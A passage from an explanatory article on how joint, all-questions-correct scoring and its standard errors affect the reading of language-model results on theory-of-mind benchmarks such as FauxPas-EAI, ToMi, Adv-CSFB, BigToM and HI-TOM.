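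Some critics reply that the gentler metrics are bad substitutes. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that on a word-unscrambling task, the number of wrong tokens correlated poorly with whether the answer was right, which is what people usually care about. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, questions how Schaeffer and colleagues decided what counts as a jump in BIG-Bench. Four successively larger models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would fall below their threshold, even though the last increase is clearly large.

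Other critics have found jumps that remain when the marking is continuous. The original paper, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), had already reported three tasks on which performance rose sharply even under metrics that give partial credit. Three later studies have more direct evidence:

- Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models and compared their scores on 12 datasets with their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On four of the datasets, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. On the two exam datasets where they checked it, the probability that the models gave to the correct option showed the same threshold.
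- Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times from different random starting points. At some sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers and a group that hadn't, with few in between. The split was still there when they used a continuous measure of error, although the average across runs improved gradually with size.
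- Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small models through training on tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then leapt between one saved version of the model and the next. When they copied the later version's attention patterns (which govern what earlier text the model draws on) into the earlier version, it recovered most of the ability.

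The last two studies used small models, so we can't tell from them how often this happens in the largest ones. But they show that some jumps are real changes in what a model can do. All-or-nothing marking can also produce a jump without such a change, so it's still unsafe to infer a real change from a jump in the joint score alone.

Comparing the joint score with the separate accuracies usually shows why the joint score rose. If a new model's joint score on six-question stories rises from 26% to 53% while its accuracy on each question rises from 80% to 90%, steady improvement is enough to explain the change. If the separate accuracies also jump, joint scoring does not fully explain the rise. If the joint score rises while the separate accuracies stay the same, the model is making as many mistakes as before, but they fall in fewer sets.

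### How precise is a joint score?

A benchmark contains only a sample of the stories its designers could have written, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how large such differences typically are. For a joint score J based on n independent sets, it is

√(J × (1 − J) / n)

In the standard error of a joint score, n is the number of pairs or stories, not the number of questions. If a model passes 12 of the 44 stories in FauxPas-EAI, its joint score is 27% and the standard error is about 6.7 points. Using the benchmark's 176 questions as n would give 3.4 points, which makes the result look twice as precise as it is.

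The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, here from 14% to 40%. It relies on a normal approximation that works badly for small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of benchmark results and found that with 100 questions, these 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The method fails most obviously when a model scores zero, because the formula then gives a standard error of zero, as if the true score were certain to be zero.

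Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which standard statistics software can calculate, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Wilson interval is 16% to 42% for 12 passes in 44 stories and 0% to 8% for no passes, so a model that scores zero could still have some ability.

Aggregate accuracy needs more care, because answers to questions about the same story may be right or wrong together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which adjust the ordinary standard error for how much scores in the same group tend to be above or below average together. If every question in a group always has the same result, the group counts as a single observation.

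Miller's examples from Anthropic models show that the adjustment can be large or small. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one was 0.44. On another reading test, RACE-H, the two differed by only about 10%.

Positive covariance between the two answers in a pair raises the joint score but also makes the average less certain. Models A and B both had an average accuracy of 75% on 200 questions, which gives an ordinary standard error of 3.1 points. Model A always got both questions in a pair right or both wrong, so its 200 answers contain only 100 separate pieces of information, and its standard error clustered by pair is 4.3 points. Model B's clustered standard error is 2.5 points because it never got both questions in a pair wrong.

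Using one result per story accounts for correlation between questions within a story, but not for correlation between stories. Designers often write several stories from one template, and a model that succeeds on one may succeed on all of them. Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of stories from each template and ρ is the correlation between their results. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of the design effect.

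*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much a small model's score varied between samples of 100 mathematics problems. The standard deviation was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals for the ten-template samples contained the true score only about half the time.

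Shared sources sometimes matter less. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, Qiu found that tasks from the same project were only weakly correlated. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of all of them raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

FauxPas-EAI's matched stories could have the same problem. If the correlation between a faux pas story and its control were 0.5, the standard error would rise from 6.7 points to 8.2. Evaluators can allow for this by treating each matched pair as one group in the clustered calculation. They can also estimate the standard error by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole groups and recalculating the score. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this, keeping all paraphrases of a question together. Qiu found that such resampling still gives intervals that are too narrow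 when there are very few groups, and suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results instead.

Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Messing, which found that typical evaluation methods produced standard errors that were 40% to 60% too small.

### Comparing two models on the same sets

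When two models answer the same questions, comparing only their totals discards information. Stories that are hard for both models or easy for both don't help to show which model is better. Miller recommends a paired comparison, which looks at the difference between the models on each item. For joint scores, each set of questions counts as one item.

Suppose two models answer all the questions about 100 independent stories.

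| | Second model passes | Second model fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model passes | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First model fails | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The first model leads by 10 points, 60% to 50%. If we knew only these two scores, the standard error of the difference would be 7 points and the 95% interval would run from about −4 to 24, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

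The paired comparison scores each story 1 if only the first model passed it, −1 if only the second did, and 0 if they had the same result. The average is still 10 points, but its standard error is only 4.4 points, so the interval runs from about 1 to 19 points and excludes zero. The estimate is more precise because the models had the same result on 80 of the 100 stories.

Bowyer and colleagues found that normal approximations are also unreliable for paired comparisons in small tests. A simple alternative uses only the 20 stories on which the models disagreed. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any one of these stories. A split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would then happen about 4% of the time, so the result is moderate evidence that the first model is better.

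Designers can use the same reasoning to decide how many stories to write. With this much disagreement between the models, a benchmark would need about 150 independent stories to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference. Detecting smaller differences would take many more. In an example with different assumptions, Miller calculates that detecting a three-point difference would take about 969 independent questions. For a joint score, that would mean 969 independent sets. Adding questions to each story would not make up for having too few stories.

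## All-correct story scores in FauxPas-EAI, ToMi and Adv-CSFB

Shapira and colleagues cited FauxPas-EAI, ToMi and Adv-CSFB as precedents for pairing questions. On all three benchmarks, the models' story-level scores were well below their average accuracy. Part of that gap is expected, because a model must answer three, four or six questions correctly to pass a story. The rest depends on how the models' mistakes were spread across the stories. The results date from 2019 and 2023 and the models are long out of date, so the figures are now more useful for understanding joint scores than for judging AI.

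### The faux pas test for children

A faux pas is a remark that someone makes without realising that the listener won't want to hear it. *Faux Pas Recognition Test (Child Version)* (Baron-Cohen, O’Riordan and colleagues, 1999) tests whether children notice one. In one story, James gives Richard a toy airplane for his birthday. Months later, James drops it while they are playing. Richard tells him not to worry, because he never liked the airplane, which somebody gave him for his birthday. The examiner then asks four questions.

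| Question | Right answer | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: did someone say something that they should not have said? | Yes | The child notices the faux pas |
| Identification: what did they say that they should not have said? | That he never liked the airplane | The child has the right remark in mind |
| Comprehension: what did James give Richard? | A toy airplane | The child followed the story |
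| False belief: did Richard remember that James gave it to him? | No | The child sees a mistake, not malice |

A child gets one point for a story if all four answers are right and zero otherwise. Children aged 9 to 11 averaged 8.2 points on ten such stories.

The examiner also scores ten control stories separately. In the one that matches the airplane story, Simon drops a toy car that he gave Robert, and Robert says it was only an accident. The right answer to the detection question is "no". When a child says "no", the examiner skips the identification question, because there is no remark to identify, and the point depends on the other three answers.

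### Language models take the test

Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg (2023) gave these 20 stories to 14 language models in *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?*. Eight models never got a whole story right. The other six had these results on the ten faux pas stories. The predicted figures are independence predictions, given as a number of stories.

| Model | Detection | Identification | Comprehension | False belief | Predicted complete stories | Actual complete stories |
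|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 6 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 2.9 | 3 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2.4 | 3 |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Flan-T5-xl | 5 | 9 | 10 | 7 | 3.2 | 4 |
| Flan-T5-large | 9 | 5 | 9 | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| T5-11b | 8 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 2.2 | 1 |

The best models answered every question correctly on four stories, about half the children's average. But every result is within two stories of the number predicted from the separate accuracies, so the joint scores add little information.

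The separate columns show that GPT-3 identified the tactless remark in eight stories but noticed a faux pas in only five. In at least three stories, then, it identified the remark but failed to say that there was a faux pas. The identification question is easier in one respect, because its wording reveals that somebody said something wrong. Under the clinical procedure, a child who had missed the faux pas would not be asked that question.

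The same wording caused more trouble on the control stories, where the researchers asked all four questions even after a "no" to the first. The five models in the table other than ChatGPT scored zero because they got the identification question wrong on all ten controls, either quoting an innocent remark or inventing one. GPT-3's zero is misleading, because it correctly said that nobody in any of the ten stories had said anything they shouldn't have, and it got ten comprehension questions and seven false-belief questions right. Under the clinical rule, which skips identification after a "no", it would have scored seven out of ten.

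Flan-T5-large and T5-11b would have scored zero under either rule. They identified most of the faux pas but never correctly classified a control story as having none, so they were probably answering "yes" to almost everything. Scoring the two kinds of story separately, as the clinical test does, makes this bias easy to see.

ChatGPT got nine of the ten control stories completely right, partly because the researchers tested it on its website, where its earlier answers stayed in the conversation. In later tests through OpenAI's API, they found that its advantage on the identification question had come from this message history, which helped it stay consistent.

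Joint scoring also requires marking each answer clearly right or wrong, which isn't always possible when a model answers freely. Shapira and colleagues let ChatGPT answer the detection question in its own words and judged all 20 replies equivocal, although 18 contained the right answer. When it had to say "yes" or "no", it got 16 right.

A single faulty question can make a model fail a whole story. The false-belief question for the toy car story swaps the names. It asks whether Simon knew that Robert had given him the car, although Simon had given it to Robert, and the expected answer is "yes". A model that read the story carefully could reasonably answer "no" and lose the point. *Garbage In, Reasoning Out?* (2025), an audit of benchmarks of this kind, traced a substantial portion of each model's errors to faulty data.

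### GPT-4 and the constant-answer baseline

ChatGPT drafted a few of the 44 stories in the full FauxPas-EAI benchmark, and experts corrected the drafts. In the later comparison of 15 models, Shapira and colleagues reported both the share of questions and the share of stories that each model got right. The predicted story score here is the question score raised to the fourth power.

| | Questions right | Predicted joint score | Actual joint score |
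|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 30% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73% | 28% | 25% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 68% | 21% | 18% |
| text-davinci-003 | 67% | 20% | 7% |
| Constant answer | 55% | 9% | 30% |

GPT-4 answered 74% of the questions correctly, but it got every question right in only 12 of the 44 faux pas stories (27%). Most of this drop comes from requiring every answer in a story to be correct. A model that got each question right 74% of the time, independently, would complete about 13 stories. The joint score therefore gives no reason to think GPT-4 was worse at faux pas than its average already implied.

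We can't conclude that GPT-4's answers were independent, because the 74% figure pools four kinds of question and two kinds of story. The prediction could be quite different if we had separate figures for each. If GPT-4 got the identification question wrong on every control story, as most of the earlier models did, all 12 of its complete stories would be faux pas stories, and it would have passed 55% of those. The two published totals can't rule this out. The same problem might explain why text-davinci-003, listed as GPT-3 in the earlier test, completed three stories when the prediction was about nine.

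Shapira and colleagues also note that GPT-4 did worse than the constant-answer baseline, which scored 30%. The difference is one story, 12 against 13. It's also hard to tell what the baseline did. They define it as always giving the most frequent answer in the dataset. If that answer is "no", the baseline would get one question right on the airplane story (Richard didn't remember) and one on the toy car story (nobody said anything wrong). It would score about 25% by question and never get a whole story right, because no comprehension question has "no" as its answer. The reported 55% by question and 30% by story must come from some other rule, perhaps one that picks from a list of options, but they don't specify it.

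Whatever rule the baseline used, its correct answers were heavily concentrated in certain stories. It answered every question correctly in more than three times as many stories as would be expected from its score on individual questions. A fixed rule can easily produce this pattern if it suits one kind of story and not the other. GPT-4's all-correct score relative to the baseline's is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 understood less than a program that ignores the story, especially since GPT-4 scored 19 points higher on individual questions.

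### ToMi in 2019

A computer program generates the stories in ToMi, which are about people moving objects between containers. In one, Carter and Abigail are on the porch, where there is a potato in a green suitcase. After Abigail goes into the hall, Carter moves the potato to a green envelope. A third character, Oliver, dislikes the kitchen and wanders into the hall, but neither detail matters. Le and colleagues ask six questions about every story.

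| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Reality: where is the potato? | envelope |
| Memory: where was it in the beginning? | suitcase |
| First-order: where will Carter look for it? | envelope |
| First-order: where will Abigail look for it? | suitcase |
| Second-order: where does Carter think Abigail will look? | suitcase |
| Second-order: where does Abigail think Carter will look? | suitcase |

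Le and colleagues define joint accuracy over a set of stories S as

(1/|S|) × Σ<sub>s∈S</sub> Π<sub>q∈Q(s)</sub> 1(â<sub>q</sub> = a<sub>q</sub>)

Here Q(s) is the set of questions about story s, and the last term is 1 when the model's answer â matches the right answer a and 0 otherwise.

The story includes Oliver because of a flaw in the earlier benchmark by Nematzadeh and colleagues. Each type of story followed a fixed template, so Le and colleagues could write a short list of rules that answered every question correctly without tracking any character. For "Where will Sally look?", the rules checked whether the word "exited" appeared after the object's first location, without checking who had left. If it did, they gave the object's location just before the last exit, and otherwise its latest location.

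To keep such rules from working, they used the same random generator for every type of story. It shuffles the order in which people leave and objects move, and sometimes sends a character back into the room or into a different one. It also inserts up to two movements by an uninvolved character and up to two irrelevant statements about likes and dislikes. The program tracks what each character believes, and discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of true-belief, false-belief and second-order false-belief stories.

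Le and colleagues tested their rules on the new stories, along with three neural networks of a kind that predates today's language models.

| | Average accuracy | Average to the sixth power | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 77.5% | 22% | 36.5% |
| Memory Network | 77.2% | 21% | 44.3% |
| Relation Network | 86.0% | 40% | 57.4% |
| Recurrent Entity Network | 90.6% | 55% | 66.8% |

The rules and the Memory Network have almost the same average score, but the share of stories in which every question was answered correctly is eight points higher for the network. This is a real example of the difference between Model A and Model B, since the network made about as many mistakes as the rules but in fewer stories.

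All four joint scores on ToMi were well above the prediction, while the models' scores on FauxPas-EAI were at or below it. This is probably because ToMi mixes stories that were easy for these systems with stories that they nearly always failed. The Relation Network was right at least 95% of the time when a question didn't involve a false belief. When one did, the network got 10% of first-order and 18% of second-order questions right. It evidently tended to answer with the object's real location, which is enough to get every question right in a story where nobody is mistaken, provided it also correctly identifies where the object started.

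A joint accuracy of 57% therefore coincided with almost no ability to handle false beliefs. Requiring all six answers to be correct stopped easy memory and reality questions from inflating the score, as Le and colleagues intended, but easy stories could still inflate it. Readers need the results for each type of story to see that effect. The rules are further evidence of it, since they answered all six questions correctly in over a third of the stories without ever checking who had left the room.

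### ToMi in 2023

Shapira and colleagues created ToMi′ by taking 30 ToMi stories and turning the questions into sentences to complete, such as "Chloe will look for the boots in the". An appendix gives full results for two OpenAI models. The predictions below assume two first-order and two second-order questions per story, as in the original.

| | text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | 100% | 100% |
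| Memory | 96.6% | 90.0% |
| First-order | 61.6% | 73.3% |
| Second-order | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| **Joint score without second-order questions** | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Predicted | 37% | 48% |
| **Joint score on all six questions** | 10.3% | 17.2% |
| Predicted | 2% | 8% |

Without the second-order questions, text-davinci-003 scored 20.6%, much lower than the predicted 37%. With so few stories, the difference could be due to chance. The score corresponds to 6 stories out of 29 (one of the 30 seems to be missing from the joint scores), and its 95% Wilson interval of 10% to 38% just includes the prediction.

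Text-davinci-003's accuracy of 61.6% on first-order questions is 37 right answers out of 60, with two questions in each of 30 stories. One right answer per story would make only 30, so the model must have got both right in at least seven stories. It also made one memory mistake, which could have spoiled one of those seven. It completed six stories, the fewest possible with these scores; the most possible was 18. Even allowing for the missing story, it must have got exactly one of the two first-order questions right in at least 21 of the 30 stories.

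On these stories, the model usually got one character's belief right and the other's wrong. It may have found one kind of character much easier, such as the one who stays in the room and knows where the object is. If it had answered nearly all of those questions correctly and about 23% of the others, the independence prediction would be about 22%, and the low joint score would need no further explanation. Or it may have been about equally accurate on both, but usually got one wrong when it got the other right, perhaps by naming the same place for two people who would look in different ones. The pooled figure of 61.6% is consistent with both explanations, which is a good reason to publish accuracy for each question in the set as well as for each type.

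Adding the second-order questions reverses the comparison with the prediction. Text-davinci-003 answered every question correctly in three stories, when the prediction was less than one, and GPT-3.5 did so in five, when the prediction was about two. Text-davinci-003 got only a quarter of second-order questions right overall, but it got both right in three of the six stories where it had everything else right. Those three may have been stories in which nobody was mistaken about anything. Three stories is very little evidence, but the reversal shows that a model can score above the prediction on one set of questions and below it on another set from the same benchmark.

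Shapira and colleagues also report GPT-3.5's joint scores inconsistently. The main text gives 48% without second-order questions and 27% with them, while the appendix gives 41.3% and 17.2%. Both the 2023 preprint and the peer-reviewed version contain this mismatch, and neither explains it. This matters here because 48% is exactly the joint score expected under independence, while 41.3% is below it. The main text and appendix agree on text-davinci-003, so the argument about its first-order answers is unaffected.

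Shapira and colleagues used the ToMi′ scores to argue that models were recognising the Sally-Anne story instead of reasoning about beliefs. GPT-4 scored 87% on ToM-k, a set of moved-object stories by the psychologist Michal Kosinski that contains only false beliefs and first-order questions. On ToMi′ it scored 52% without second-order questions and 20% with them. Shapira and colleagues may well be right, given how the models did on altered stories. But the ToMi′ scores require four or six right answers per story, so some of the difference probably comes from the joint scoring. Accuracy on first-order questions alone would have been a fairer comparison. Text-davinci-003, which also scored 87% on ToM-k, answered 61.6% of the first-order questions in ToMi′ correctly but had a joint score of 21%.

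### Altered stories in Adv-CSFB

Adv-CSFB starts from Kosinski's stories and changes details that should change the answer. Some stories are about a container with a misleading label, such as a bottle of beer labelled "wine", and the others are about an object that someone moves. Besides the true-belief label stories, in which the label is correct, Shapira and colleagues wrote up to four trickier versions of each original. These follow alterations that the psychologist Tomer Ullman had used to make models fail. In the trickier label stories, the container may be transparent, the character may be unable to read, someone trustworthy may tell her what is inside, or she may have written the label herself.

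The moved-object stories have similar alterations. GPT-4 did well on the originals and on versions in which somebody tells the character about the move (83.3%). It did worse than the older model text-davinci-002 on the other three alterations.

| Alteration | text-davinci-002 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The question is about the other person in the story | 93.8% | 68.8% |
| The object is on a container, not in it | 71.4% | 0% |
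| The container is transparent | 66.7% | 0% |

A possible explanation from Shapira and colleagues is that people rarely write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may lean towards surprising endings. In most of the altered stories, though, the character believes the truth.

Each version has three sentences to complete. For the beer bottle, the first is about what Mark would see if he opened it, the second about what he believes is inside, and the third about what he tells a friend he has found. GPT-4 got 75% of the questions and 57% of the stories right, and text-davinci-003 got 79% of the questions and 61% of the stories right.

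It isn't clear what counts as a story. The paper lists 40 stories, apparently Kosinski's originals, and 183 questions, but elsewhere it describes the 183 as examples with several questions each. A score of 61% is impossible with 40 stories, because 24 correct would be 60% and 25 would be 62.5%. Most likely each of the 183 versions counted as a story, with three answers to get right.

On that reading, GPT-4's joint score would be 0.75 cubed, or 42%, if its three answers were independent, but it actually scored 57%. The difference is unsurprising because the second and third sentences both depend on what Mark believes, so a model that gets one right will usually get the other right too. If GPT-4 had always been right about the real contents, and had always got the two belief sentences both right or both wrong, an average of 75% would have produced a joint score of 62.5%. Its score was not far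 below that, so the two belief sentences were in effect closer to one question than two.

The constant-answer baseline benefits from the same overlap. It got 32% of the questions right and every question right in 25% of the stories, compared with the 3% expected if correct answers were independent. In a true-belief version, "beer" correctly completes all three sentences, so a rule that repeats one answer can pass without using the text.

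GPT-4 failed completely on two kinds of altered story, but neither of its overall scores shows this. Grouping all versions of each original story into one set would have revealed this, because GPT-4 would have failed every moved-object set that included a transparent container or an object on top of a container, however well it did on the familiar version.

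## Matched stories and nested belief questions

Roughly speaking, BigToM has a true-belief and a false-belief version of each situation, and a model gets credit for the false-belief version only if it also passes the true-belief one. HI-TOM has five questions about each story, and each question adds another person's point of view. Both benchmarks include the easy questions from the start, so nobody has to match them to the hard ones afterwards.

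### One sentence about Noor

A customer asks Noor, a barista, for an oat milk latte, so she fills a pitcher with oat milk. While she is busy, a coworker who didn't hear the order swaps the oat milk for almond milk. In the next sentence, Noor either sees the swap or doesn't, and this alone determines whether her belief about the milk is true.

In *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023), Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues had GPT-4 write 200 situations like this one, then combined the sentences in different ways to make 5,000 test items. Their main results cover three kinds of inference.

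| Inference | True-belief version | False-belief version |
|---|---|---|
| Forward belief: from what Noor saw to what she believes | She sees the swap, so she believes the pitcher contains almond milk | She doesn't see it, so she believes the pitcher contains oat milk |
| Forward action: from what Noor saw to what she does | She sees the swap, so she goes back to the fridge for oat milk | She doesn't see it, so she makes the latte with the milk in the pitcher |
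| Backward belief: from what Noor does to what she believes | She goes back to the fridge, so she believes the pitcher contains almond milk | She uses the pitcher, so she believes it contains oat milk |

A model that overlooked the swap would get the false-belief version right by accident, so Gandhi and colleagues counted a correct answer there only if the model had also passed the true-belief version. GPT-4 got these results without a worked example. Some versions of the story state Noor's initial belief, and others leave the model to infer it.

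| | True belief | False belief | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward belief, initial belief unstated | 99% | 98% | 97% |
| Forward belief, initial belief stated | 91% | 99% | 90% |
| Forward action, initial belief unstated | 98% | 81% | 79% |
| Forward action, initial belief stated | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Backward belief, initial belief unstated | 86% | 53% | 40% |
| Backward belief, initial belief stated | 62% | 77% | 40% |

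GPT-4 was close to human performance on both forward inferences. On the backward inference, people scored 82% on the true-belief version and 72% on the false-belief version. If the same people answered both versions, their joint score was between 54% and 72%, so GPT-4 was well behind them.

The other models (GPT-3.5, text-davinci-003, two versions of Claude and LLaMA-65B) did worse. Most could predict what a character would do when her belief was true but not when it was false. On backward inference they generally scored far below chance, so they reliably attributed the wrong belief.

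GPT-4's joint score on backward inference was 40% whether or not the character's initial belief was stated, but stating it made GPT-4 more likely to say that she still held that belief, whatever she did next. The two versions offer the same two answers, and a different one is correct in each, so a model that gets exactly one version right must have given the same answer twice. Subtracting the joint score from the accuracy on each version gives the share of situations in which the model repeated each answer. With the initial belief unstated, GPT-4 said in both versions that the character knew about the change in 46% of situations, and said in both that she didn't know in 13%. With the initial belief stated, those shares were 22% and 37%.

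GPT-4 got both versions wrong in only about 1% of situations. Getting both wrong would have meant reading Noor's behaviour backwards, taking her use of the almond milk as a sign that she knew about it. Because GPT-4 so rarely got both wrong, its joint score was almost as low as its separate accuracies allowed. This was true of all three inferences and all four ways of prompting that Gandhi and colleagues tried. The independence prediction for backward inference was 46% to 48%, but that prediction assumes a model will sometimes get both versions wrong by chance. For matched stories with two opposite answers, the lower limit, a + b − 1, is a better guess at the joint score of a model that isn't guessing at random.

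One worked example in the prompt raised the joint score on backward inference to about 50%, and an example with written-out reasoning raised it to about 60%. Gandhi and colleagues warn that copying the reasoning template is enough to solve most items, so the second gain may not reflect better social reasoning.

GPT-4 did best on stories it had written itself, which could have given it an unfair advantage. To test this, Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 2 write another set. GPT-4 scored about as well on those stories, and better than Claude 2 did.

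### Eight versions of every task

Kosinski adopted a much stricter rule after critics pointed out that his original tasks had no true-belief controls. In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2023), he tested 11 models on 40 tasks, each made up of eight short stories. In one task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate".

| Version | What happens | What Sam tells a friend she has found |
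|---|---|---|
| False belief | Sam reads the label and doesn't look inside | A bag of chocolate |
| Open container | Sam looks inside before reading the label | A bag of popcorn |
| Correct label | The label says "popcorn" | A bag of popcorn |
| Informed protagonist | Sam's cousin tells her to ignore the label, and she believes her cousin | A bag of popcorn |

The other four stories swap popcorn and chocolate to detect models that simply favor one of the words. For each story, the model completed one sentence about what is in the bag and another about what Sam says. Kosinski reset the model after every completion so that earlier answers couldn't affect later ones. To pass a task, the model had to get all 16 completions right.

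GPT-4 passed 30 of the 40 tasks (75%). GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 each passed 20%, and the older models passed none. The 2024 version in the journal PNAS gives the same results.

Requiring 16 right answers magnifies small differences in accuracy. If the completions were independent, a model would need to get 90% of them right to pass 20% of the tasks, and 98% to pass 75%. The completions surely weren't independent, but the jump from 20% to 75% could still reflect a modest improvement in accuracy.

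Kosinski compares GPT-4's result with that of six-year-olds in past studies, who hadn't taken his tests. Schidelko and Rakoczy found that many children of that age fail true-belief questions that look trivially easy. Six-year-olds might therefore do considerably worse under Kosinski's rule than they did on the usual false-belief tasks, which may make the comparison unfair to GPT-4.

The rule can also be too lenient because it depends on a single run with the model's randomness at its lowest setting. When Kosinski raised the randomness and sampled 1,000 completions, GPT-4 wrongly had Sam report a bag of chocolate 11.5% of the time in the version where she had already looked inside. It answered the false-belief version correctly every time.

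### Which controls?

A joint rule can catch only the mistakes that its controls test for. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a letter about Kosinski's study, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) suggest adding stories with transparent containers. They suspect that developers have trained newer models to solve theory-of-mind tasks, which would lead the models to attribute false beliefs to characters whenever a story has the familiar structure. None of Kosinski's controls for the label stories involves a transparent container. If one had, GPT-4's score of 75% might have been far lower, given its failures on the transparent containers in Adv-CSFB.

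Such a failure wouldn't have to come from special training, though. Gandhi and colleagues found that GPT-4 made fewer of these mistakes when they added a line saying the character could see through the container. This result fits Hu and colleagues' warning about demands unrelated to beliefs.

Newer models still make such mistakes. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, including GPT-5, Claude and DeepSeek-R1. All three got full marks on first- and second-order versions of the Sally-Anne story. They then wrote 14 new tasks based on seven known ways of altering such stories. With reasoning switched on, Claude got full marks on every altered label story. With reasoning off, Claude answered that Jake would believe a box contained Nike shoes because of the label, although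 Jake had filled the box with toys and written the label himself, and it changed its answer when asked why.

The altered moved-object stories were harder, and every model failed both tasks of this type. In one, Adu leaves a flower on top of a chest and goes to school, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. Claude called this "a classic false belief task" and answered that Adu would look on the chest. The expected answer depends on noticing that the flower is in plain view on the suitcase. That is fair, but a person might also reasonably expect Adu to start with the chest, and two tasks are too few to show whether the failures came from poor wording or poor reasoning.

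If de Haan and colleagues had required a model to pass every alteration of a base story, Claude with reasoning would have passed the label set and failed the moved-object set. Its average over the 14 tasks would have been 71%, roughly what a model with scattered failures might also get. De Haan and colleagues think training models to reason has made them more reliable at finding solutions they could already reach, without giving them a new kind of social reasoning. If so, reasoning should raise joint scores more than averages, because occasional lapses lower joint scores more.

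### Smaller models on matched stories

Most open-weight models of modest size still do badly on stories that differ only in what a character saw. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* uses 12 scenarios in 16 versions each, or 192 passages, in which one character puts an object somewhere and another character moves it. In half of the passages, the first character is present for the move. Each passage stops just before the final word, and the researchers compared the probabilities a model assigned to the original and new locations.

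Only 14 of the 41 models reliably shifted their probabilities according to whether the character was present. People got 82.7% of the passages right, compared with 74.5% for the best models and 56.4% for the average model. A program that always names the original location would get 50%, only 6.4 percentage points below the average model.

The researchers scored each passage separately. If they had paired the true- and false-belief versions, the best models would have had a joint score somewhere between 49% and 74.5%. Each of the 613 human participants read only one passage, which prevented them from noticing the pattern but also means we can't calculate a human joint score to compare with the models'.

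Pairs like these need identical final sentences. Both people and models were more likely to choose the original location when the sentence began "John thinks" than when it began "John looks in". If the false-belief version used the first wording and the true-belief version used the second, a model could get both right partly because of the verb.

BigToM's backward inference remains difficult for small models too. In *Simulated Annealing Enhances Theory-of-Mind Reasoning in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), small models scored between 57.5% and 86% on the true-belief version and between 40% and 46.5% on the false-belief version. Their joint scores therefore could not have exceeded 46.5%.

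A larger recent comparison reports only question-level accuracy. In *Jev-ToM*, Chung, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models 1,200 questions from BigToM. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, released in 2026, got 85.1% right, slightly less than the 86.9% for GPT-3.5, from 2023. But half of the questions were controls, and Luna was using its low-effort setting. Without a score for matched pairs, we can't tell whether the two models made the same mistakes.

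### What Charlotte thinks Benjamin thinks

*HI-TOM* was the first benchmark to go beyond second-order beliefs. A program generates its stories, which have five characters and between one and three chapters. In one, all five characters are in a workshop, where a pear is in a red treasure chest. They leave one at a time:

1. Emma moves the pear to a blue suitcase and leaves.
2. Charlotte leaves.
3. Benjamin leaves.
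4. Aiden moves the pear to a blue crate and leaves.
5. Isabella moves it back to the red treasure chest and leaves.

The benchmark's template produces five questions, which for this story could be these.

| Order | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Where is the pear really? | red treasure chest |
| 1 | Where does Isabella think the pear is? | red treasure chest |
| 2 | Where does Aiden think Isabella thinks it is? | blue crate |
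| 3 | Where does Benjamin think Aiden thinks Isabella thinks it is? | blue suitcase |
| 4 | Where does Charlotte think Benjamin thinks Aiden thinks Isabella thinks it is? | blue suitcase |

Every question from order one upwards can be answered in the same way, by finding where the pear was when the first of the named characters left. A model that had learned this rule could answer the fourth-order question without reasoning about four nested beliefs. This may be the kind of rule that Lu and colleagues suspected their small models of learning.

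Half of the stories include deceptive messages, which make the rule harder to apply. For example, after everyone has left the workshop, Aiden announces that the pear is in a blue drawer. Under the instructions, the model must assume that people trust anyone who left the room later than they did. Charlotte left before Aiden, so she now believes the pear is in the drawer, but Isabella left after him and doesn't. A wrong answer may therefore mean the model failed to apply a rather artificial rule about trust.

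### Reading a score that can only fall

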